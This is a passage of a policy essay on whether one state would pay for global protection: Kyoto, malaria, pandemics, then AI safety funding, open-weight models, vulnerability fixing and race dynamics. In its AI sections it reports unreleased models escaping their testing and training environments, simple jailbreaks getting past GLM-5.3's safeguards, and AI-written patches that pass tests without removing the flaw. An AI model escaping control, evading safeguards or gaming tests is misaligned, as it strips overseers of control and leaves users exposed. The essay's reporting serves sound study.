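| Benefits | 0 | 12 | 96 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 | 217–338 |

The cost for the world is lower because it takes into account the money that eastern European countries would make by selling spare emission permits. The American cost could have been from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries traded permits, but even the lowest figure is more than seven times the American benefit. The benefits would have been small because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

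On these figures, the treaty would have cost the world at least twice what it was worth, so the United States wasn't free riding when it refused.

The assumption that the United States would gain nothing by acting alone is doubtful. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so American cuts should have brought Americans some of the $12 billion benefit, unless polluting industries moved abroad. Correcting the assumption hardly changes the comparison, though, because the cost is $325 billion.

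Sunstein claims only that both parties had a rough sense that the treaty would cost Americans a lot and achieve little, not that senators had seen this table. Officials disagreed about the cost. An early Clinton administration analysis estimated that the treaty would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bills, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein thinks the second figure was wildly inflated, but it got a lot of publicity.

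The ozone treaty also let developing countries start later, yet the Senate approved it unanimously. The exemption that senators cited against Kyoto was thus not enough on its own to make them reject a treaty, although Kyoto gave developing countries no start date at all and their emissions were growing fast. The expected cost explains the different votes better than the exemption does.

### Were the estimates too low?

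Critics say the Kyoto figures leave out much of what climate change could do. Magraw argues that nobody can put a meaningful price on a shift in ocean currents, or on the unfairness of harming countries that caused little of the problem. Developing countries had also refused to accept limits until richer ones showed that they would cut their own emissions. If American cuts had persuaded China and India to follow, the benefit would have been far larger than the table shows. Sunstein accepts that this was possible but calls it a gamble.

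A much more recent estimate changes the sum most. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) used data from 1960 to 2019 to examine what happened to output per person after the world as a whole was unexpectedly warm. It found that an extra degree of global warmth lowers American output per person by more than 10 per cent when the effect peaks. Older studies compared output with temperatures inside each country and found much smaller effects. Bilal and Känzig attribute the difference to droughts, storms and heatwaves, which are more closely related to global temperature than to local temperature.

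They conclude that each ton of carbon dioxide costs Americans $226, compared with $22 by the older method. At the higher figure, the United States would gain by eliminating 86 per cent of its emissions even if no other country did anything. With the older damage estimates, it would gain by eliminating about 30 per cent, and most of those cuts would cost nothing. International agreement would still be valuable, because each ton costs the world $1,367, about six times what it costs Americans.

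The researchers advise caution about the result because their margins of error are wide and a full degree is several times larger than the temperature surprises in their data. If the American benefit from Kyoto were ten times Nordhaus and Boyer's figure, it would be $120 billion, more than the lowest estimate of the cost but well below the central one. Research published in 2025 bears on whether the refusal was wise, not on why it happened.

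### American climate policy since Kyoto

In place of Kyoto, the Bush administration set a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of output by 18 per cent between 2002 and 2012. That ratio fell by 21 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while carbon dioxide emissions rose by 19 per cent. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate emissions from vehicles. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and repealed many of them in 2025.

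The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 successor to Kyoto, for the second time in January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), it will also leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, though it was the first industrialised country to ratify it. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to a UN report described in Borenstein's *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026). The report attributed the rise to growing electricity demand and a recovery in coal power.

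In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding and repealed the vehicle standards. EPA (2026) argued mainly that Congress had never given it the authority to set them. It also called the standards futile, calculating that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.037°C by 2100. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it observed that agencies "whittle away" at very large problems. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reported that a challenge by Massachusetts, California and others was still pending on 19 November.

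Avoiding even a small change in temperature can be worth a lot of money. In 2009 the EPA attributed 4.3 per cent of the world's emissions, or about 1.7 billion tonnes a year, to American vehicles. Emissions on that scale would cost Americans about $37 billion a year at the older estimate of $22 a ton, and about $380 billion at $226. Whether the standards were worth keeping depends on how that damage compares with the cost of avoiding the emissions, which can't be judged from the temperature change alone.

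Sunstein's explanation fits the refusal of Kyoto better than it fits the later record. American policy has reversed several times since 2009, usually after the presidency changed hands, and the country's real costs and benefits can't have reversed as often. Magraw's explanation, which stresses hostility to regulation, ties to the oil industry and bitter partisanship, accounts for the reversals better. But it accounts less well for the 1997 vote, when no senator of either party voted against the resolution.

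### Malaria: a willing payer and the wrong method

In 1955, WHO began its campaign to eradicate malaria. Workers sprayed the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT, because many mosquitoes that carry malaria rest there after biting. If spraying stopped transmission for long enough, the parasite would die out in people. The method had already worked in the United States, where recorded cases fell from 15,000 in 1947 to 2,000 in 1950, according to CDC's *The History of Malaria, an Ancient Disease*.

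The United States was the largest contributor to both WHO's special malaria fund and its regular budget, as a British member of Parliament noted (Hansard, 1961). Britain had declined to give to the fund, and its health minister cited a "grave objection in principle" (Hansard, 1960). WHO's members then moved the malaria costs in stages into the regular budget, which was to cover all of them by 1964, so that every member would pay through its dues. This addressed Britain's objection, which was to voluntary gifts, and made free riding harder.

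Miller and colleagues blame the malaria campaign's failure on its reliance on one simple technique in place of a more sophisticated science of malaria control. Some mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and others bit people outdoors and never touched a sprayed wall. Lack of money was not the main obstacle. Miller and colleagues put the campaign's cost at more than $2 billion, nearly seven times the cost of eradicating smallpox.

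Malaria was also a harder target than smallpox. It had no vaccine, and people without symptoms could carry the parasite, so search teams could not just look for a rash. In parts of tropical Africa, one case could lead to a hundred or more, so stopping the disease meant preventing at least 99 per cent of infections, compared with 80 per cent in the smallpox example.

WHO gave up the campaign in 1969. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, report that the campaign eliminated malaria permanently from many regions, but that other areas lost much of their gains, sometimes in epidemics. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded 17 cases in 1963 and more than half a million in 1969, after cutting back spraying. International support then declined rapidly during the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s. Failure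 to eradicate malaria was costly because controlling it takes new money every year.

It would have been hard to predict that the campaign against smallpox would succeed and the one against malaria would fail. In 1953 WHO's director-general proposed eradicating smallpox, and several countries objected that it was technically impossible. Two years later WHO chose malaria as the disease to eradicate.

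### Pandemics: a clear interest and little money

COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. At $13.7 million a life, the value used above for asteroids, that is a loss of about $16 trillion, before counting closed businesses and schools. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, the expected American loss is about $160 billion a year.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, surveillance and protective equipment. The plan would have paid for itself if it reduced expected losses from pandemics by 4 to 6 per cent. Congress never provided most of the money. Yet in 2020, when people were already dying of COVID-19, the government had committed more than $10 billion to vaccines within months.

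The estimate is rough. Most of the dead were old, and some economists would put a lower value on lives with fewer years left. Halving that value would double the required reduction to between 8 and 12 per cent, which still seems modest. Nobody knows how often such pandemics occur or how many deaths the plan would have prevented.

Free riding doesn't explain the missing money very well. A new vaccine can protect every country, but stockpiles and laboratories in the United States mainly protect Americans, and no foreign government was going to pay for them. Congress did not fund preparations that look worth the money even for a country that cares only about itself.

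### Conditions for paying alone

| Danger | Worth the full cost to Americans? | Could American money finish the job? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids (search) | yes | yes | paid, and met the goal late |
| CFCs | yes | no | acted, then organised a treaty |
| Smallpox | yes | yes, by paying for work abroad | paid about a tenth, and the campaign succeeded |
| Unguarded Soviet material | probably | only with Russian consent | paid, with partial success |
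| Climate change (Kyoto) | not on the estimates of the time | no | refused |
| Malaria | doubtful | not with DDT | paid, and the campaign failed |
| Pandemics | probably | partly | mostly did not pay in advance |

A self-interested state will pay the full cost of protection only if its own benefit exceeds that cost. This follows from Olson's definition, so the cases can't confirm it. A state can pay part of the cost for a smaller benefit, and it may count benefits such as goodwill abroad, which probably mattered more than health when the United States decided to fight malaria overseas after eliminating it at home. Pandemics suggest that a large benefit to the state is not enough. Officials and legislators also need their own reason to act.

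Protection is complete only if the payer's own effort is enough or it can pay others to make up the difference. Malaria eradication did not meet this condition. But a state can sensibly act without meeting it, as the case for American cuts in CFCs shows.

A state that pays for work in another country needs that country's consent, unless it is ready to use force. Without consent, even a willing payer can fail completely, as Russia's closed warhead factories show. An asteroid survey requires much less consent, and a telescope in orbit requires none.

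It helps if the leading state has to give up only money and not power over a rival, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the loss of power, as when Nixon gave up working germ weapons. It also helps if the state can check the result, but the grants to Soviet weapons scientists continued for years without any such check.

A few cases can refute such conditions more easily than prove them. One programme that succeeds without a supposed requirement shows that it isn't required, but several successful programmes may share it by coincidence. If half of all programmes have some irrelevant feature, the chance that five successful ones all have it is 1 in 32. Anyone who examines 20 such features has about an even chance of finding at least one that all five share.

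These cases are also less independent than they look in a table. The same government made all the decisions, several of them during the Cold War, and the failure against malaria helped bring about the American pledge on smallpox. Kyoto and malaria are famous failures, while dangers that no government ever proposed to pay for have left few records and might follow a quite different pattern.

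## Which kinds of AI protection one state could supply

The record of earlier programmes suggests how one country might come to protect everyone from the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those dangers include systems that escape human control and people who use AI to attack computer networks or design pathogens. The leading AI power, at present the United States, would pay for protection alone if four things were true:

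1. The protection would reduce the country's own expected loss from an AI catastrophe by more than its full cost.
2. The country's own effort would be enough.
3. The cost would be money, and not the country's position against its rivals.
4. Its government would see all this and act on it.

Olson's condition for a privileged group concerns only whether one member's benefit exceeds the cost. A state's effort can be worthwhile but insufficient, as with the ozone layer, and a government may not pay for protection even when the benefit far exceeds the cost, as with pandemics.

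### What protection would be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of national income a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios of the model Jones uses to test this, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year, about $300 billion for the United States.

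An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), compares the risk from AI with that from COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Jones's result doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Voters who care mainly about themselves and their children would therefore have reason enough to pay for protection even if their state acted alone.

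But these are estimates of what protection would be worth, and Olson's condition also depends on what it would cost. Nobody has worked out the cost of full protection from AI, because nobody knows what it would consist of. For ozone, EPA could price the substitutes and model how many cancer deaths American cuts alone would prevent. No comparable model estimates how much a billion dollars of safety research would lower the chance of an AI disaster, let alone how much the United States could lower it by itself.

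The size of the danger is also disputed. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Individual answers ranged much more widely, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against. According to a column in DT Next, Jones wrote that the question had at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

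A break-even calculation avoids some of these problems. Valued at $13.7 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,700 trillion. A programme costing $1 billion a year for 20 years would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 1 in 230,000. One costing 1 per cent of national income for 20 years, about $6 trillion, would have to reduce it by about 1 in 780. The small programme is easy to justify unless the danger is extremely remote or the money achieves almost nothing. To be worthwhile, the large one would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk on the specialists' figure, or a third on the superforecasters' figure.

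### What governments spend

Public spending is far below either level. Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models and study how to make them safer. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the national standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

| Institute | Budget | Per person per year |
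|---|---|---|
| Britain | about £66 million a year (2025) | $1.30 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | 18 cents |
| United States | up to $10 million (2024) | 3 cents |

The table leaves out research grants, such as a $20 million American programme announced in 2023 and partly funded by private donors. It also leaves out defence research and what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models, which may well be more than all the institutes' budgets combined. Even so, 1 per cent of American national income is about 30,000 times the American institute's budget.

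Britain is the leading contributor among these institutes, though it builds few of the most advanced models. The United States therefore gets some free protection from British tests of American models. In 2025 Britain also started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control, with money from Canada's institute and from companies including Amazon and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. This doesn't look like a privileged group, but the sums are so small that goodwill, or the hope of influence over a new technology, could explain them as easily as a calculation of the losses they might prevent.

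### Safety methods that everyone can copy

Whether one state's effort would be enough depends on the kind of protection. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016), an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, applies Scott Barrett's types of public good to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. It classes the technical problem of controlling such a system and giving it the right values as a best-shot good, like asteroid defence. It classes preventing the country that controls the system from keeping the benefits for itself as a matter of mutual restraint.

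Grace expected governments to make a substantial effort to solve the technical problem if they were not racing one another. In a race, they might put speed ahead of safety. The essay assumes that governments lead AI development. Companies lead it today, so a state that wants safer models has to work largely through firms it does not own.

Safety research resembles a best-shot public good in one way. Once a researcher has published a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users, nobody needs to discover it again. A single state could pay for the research and for free software that makes the test easy to use.

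The comparison with asteroids fails at the next step, because a safety method protects people only from the models whose developers use it. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, and a new method would cut that to 0.1 per cent.

| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| none | 9.6% |
| nine | 1.9% |
| all ten | 1.0% |

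When nine developers adopt the method, it removes four fifths of the danger, so the research would be well worth funding. But the tenth developer then accounts for about half of the remaining risk. It might refuse because the method makes its models slower or less useful, or because it doesn't believe in the danger. Research can reduce those drawbacks, and a state can require its own companies to use the method, but it can't compel a foreign company to use it by funding better research.

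### Models that anyone can download

Keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists is closer to a weakest-link good. Anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, can run it on suitable computers. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw a model. A company that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

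Some published models have hardly any safeguards to remove. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

This would matter less if open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

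Estimates of how far open-weight models lag are somewhat longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts that lag at six to seven months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks both kinds of gap.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months |
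| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | 3 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. AISI also found a shorter gap on individual hacking tasks than on long simulated attacks, for which it had less evidence. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. All these figures compare models that the public or outside testers can use. Companies may have had more capable models in private for some time, in which case the full gap is longer.

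A leading state that guarded its own models perfectly would therefore gain a few months. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

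Z.ai had given the danger some attention. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company was giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. The weights nonetheless became widely available.

Banning American open-weight models would do little about this while people can download a better Chinese one for free. The United States helped pay to eliminate smallpox in Ethiopia, but it could not easily buy the missing protection here. Ethiopia had nothing to gain from keeping smallpox, whereas a company that publishes its weights gains users and influence, and its customers gain a model they can adapt and run privately. Defenders can use these models too. Any payment would have to outweigh those advantages, and the state would still need the company's consent and some way to check that it complied.

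### Finding flaws and fixing them

The months before a dangerous ability spreads are valuable only if people use them to prepare. In software, preparing means finding and fixing the flaws an attacker could exploit. One well-equipped organisation can find many of these flaws for the whole world, but each program's maintainers have to check and fix them, and users then have to install the new version.

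Suppose defenders find 90 per cent of the dangerous flaws in a group of programs, maintainers fix half of those, and half of the users install each fix. The average user is then protected from 22.5 per cent of the flaws. Finding every flaw would raise that only to 25 per cent, while fixing every flaw already found would double it to 45 per cent.

Project Glasswing has run into this problem. The figures below cover its first seven months and come from the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public records, as reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

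| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Between 8 September and 2 November the total rose by 11,813, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

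These figures understate what the project has achieved. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, so the ledger may be missing some repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

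Large companies can apparently keep up, while many open-source projects cannot. Some of these projects depend on a few people, and checking even a false report takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that had received a first assessment by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic was also short of people. In October it said it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

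AI could write the repairs as well, but the two models tested in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* had a low success rate. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. The models often blocked one route and left another open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Companies have since released stronger models, so this obstacle may not last, and simpler flaws may already be easier to repair.

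Even a correct repair can endanger users once it is published, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used the AI model GLM-5.3 to turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had not yet sent the repairs to users. Until the update arrives, users may be worse off than if nobody had published the fix.

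Still, money could strengthen this weak link. Open-source maintainers mostly want their software to be safe, and a government could pay engineers to help them without sending inspectors into anyone's military sites. Assuming, for illustration, that checking and repairing each outstanding flaw took $5,000 of skilled work, clearing the 4,866 reported ones would cost about $24 million. Every country that uses the software would benefit. The same money would do much less for equipment whose maker has gone out of business, or for users who never install updates.

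### Paying for a rival's safety

The leading state's safety also depends on what happens in its rivals' laboratories. If a Chinese model escaped control or was stolen, Americans could suffer as much as anyone, so the United States might gain by helping China prevent either.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied an older version of the problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Pakistan. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicly described permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authority, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would develop its own. The general idea was easy to share, but more complicated systems, such as those for tracking nuclear material, depend on practical knowledge that engineers can't easily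 write down. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding argues that scientists need "robust technical cooperation" to build enough trust to share such knowledge.

American and Russian laboratories had that kind of contact from the mid-1990s. American and Chinese laboratories began to develop it at about the same time, but the exchanges ended in 1999 after accusations of Chinese espionage. China had asked for help with coded locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about how American weapons worked.

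AI safety raises the same worry more strongly, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the technique to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than 100 times as many weights. A government that had shared such a method with a rival for safety reasons would also have helped the rival build a much better product.

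Under the relative-gains formula, sharing makes sense if the danger it removes for the sharer is greater than the rival's gain in power multiplied by the weight *w*. The answer depends on the method. Tests for whether a model can help to make a pathogen, or procedures for reporting accidents, add little to what the rival's models can do, while new training methods may add a lot. But much safety research is already public, so a rival can read it whether or not the two governments cooperate.

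Helping a rival guard its model weights falls somewhere between these. It wouldn't make the rival's models more capable, and it would keep them from thieves who might use them against Americans. But the same security measures would keep out American spies, and an American engineer who explained them would reveal something about how American laboratories protect their own models. The United States could lower that risk as it did in 1962, by describing the general design in public and leaving the rival to build its own.

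## Whether a leading AI power would hold back alone

A state that slows down its most capable AI may lose its lead over a rival that doesn't, and none of the earlier cases shows the United States giving up such a lead alone and without conditions. Whether it would do so for AI depends on how much safety it could gain by giving up its lead, and on whether the government wants to make that trade.

### The race model

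*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

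Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, giving it a payoff of roughly that amount. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains by overtaking only when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can take precautions up to that level and still win.

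If complete precautions would take ten months and the leader is three months ahead, *Δ* is 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, which takes six months, twice its lead, because the second team would rather accept the leader's fairly safe AI than win with a dangerous one. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution.

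The paper's formulas also show how the chance of disaster changes with the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the results when *µ* is 2, meaning the largest possible lead is twice what a team gives up by taking complete precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
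| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about the teams' positions. A team that doesn't know its position might be cutting safety in a race it would have won anyway, so it has less reason to take risks than a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

The model is not based on data, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that once the first developer finishes, nobody else's AI matters. But the second and third developers keep going, and their AI can cause disasters too.

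### Spending a three-month lead

Raschka put the best freely downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones in December 2026. Suppose a leader and a rival three months behind it will both run a new kind of model. Each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it, and each month a developer spends on safety work first halves its own chance.

| What they do | Chance of at least one disaster | Leader's position afterwards |
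|---|---|---|
| Neither waits | 19.0% | 3 months ahead |
| Leader alone waits 3 months | 11.1% | level |
| Leader alone waits a year | 10.0% | 9 months behind |
| Leader waits 3 months, rival adopts its methods | 2.5% | level |
| Both wait 3 months | 2.5% | 3 months ahead |

The leader can cut the danger from its own model to just 1.25 per cent by using up its lead, but this does not reduce the danger from the rival's model. Waiting another nine months would therefore be a large sacrifice that achieved very little. Most of the remaining benefit comes from getting the rival to take precautions too, either by giving it methods it is willing to use or by agreeing that both will wait.

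A leader that has used up its lead on three months of safety work will also fall behind if the next generation of models needs another three. And three months may be too short. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

### Can a leader afford to wait?

Some people think the American lead is longer. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If computing power decides the race, the United States could wait much longer than three months. But the gap between the models was short despite the long gap in chips, so a lead in chips evidently doesn't turn fully into a lead in models.

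A careful leader may also change what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for American firms that compete for the same engineers, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it. It is less likely to work on a Chinese company that recruits from a different pool, and even less likely to work on a foreign government.

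In the example, the rival runs its model whether or not the leader waits. The usual objection, that a leader who waits leaves the danger to somebody less careful, is therefore only partly right about accidents. By waiting, the leader does lose the three months in which it alone would have had the more capable model and could have used it for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

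The objection is stronger if the leader fears the rival's power. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Suppose giving up the three-month lead raises the chance that the rival pulls permanently ahead from 10 to 50 per cent. Waiting then cuts the chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points but raises the chance of losing the race by 40. Waiting is worthwhile only if the leader thinks losing would be less than a fifth as bad as the disaster.

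Much of the disagreement depends on that comparison. Two people could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions if one believes the disaster could kill everyone and the other is picturing a very expensive cyberattack. The first will probably accept the trade, and the second will not.

### What companies have given up

Companies have been the first to face this choice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has twice paused the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its closed testing environment. The second came in September, when another agent got out of a training environment. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had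 become more persistent at its tasks and did not meet OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the pause may have set the company back less than that suggests. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training can free some computers for other work. Still, OpenAI stopped without waiting for its competitors, so it gave up some speed alone.

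A company's pause is a poor guide to what a state would do. If OpenAI paused, Anthropic and Google could carry on, and the American lead over China might hardly change. A government that slowed all of them would risk that lead.

The table sorts the main steps by cost. The figure for Anthropic's engineers comes from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's report on the September pause. According to the report, Anthropic also suspended non-essential training.

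| Step | Company | Main cost | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with staff-like access | Anthropic | money, some secrecy | no |
| About 150 product engineers moved to safety and reliability | Anthropic | money, some speed | no |
| Two pauses in training | OpenAI | speed, temporarily | no |
| Common limits on capability | OpenAI (proposed) | speed | yes |
| Slower progress across the industry | Anthropic (proposed) | speed | yes |

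OpenAI and Anthropic are both willing to spend money alone, and OpenAI has stopped briefly after its own failures. Neither has promised to stay slower for years while competitors go ahead. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic commits itself to the evaluators now, but common limits on speed require the other companies in democratic countries to join. Some forms of coordination between these companies are legally difficult and so need government support. A worldwide slowdown also requires other governments to take part.

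Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of such proposals because Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made them. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. That gives competitors a reason to distrust the offer, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan, but it doesn't make the offer a bad one. In the last row of the lead-time table, where both sides wait, the leader keeps its lead, but the risk to the rival also falls from 19 to 2.5 per cent.

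### A limit that companies could measure

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also accepts that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for violations.

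The suggested limit is on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its loss is *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ, where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so companies would promise not to go below a set score.

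Four days later Anthropic's chief scientist replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, offered to work on shared measures and described loss as an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. None of this affects the loss from the first stage, so a company could respect the limit and still build a much more capable model.

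This is a serious weakness, because the limit is useful only if each company can trust the others to follow its purpose as well as its wording. Other measures could partly make up for this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

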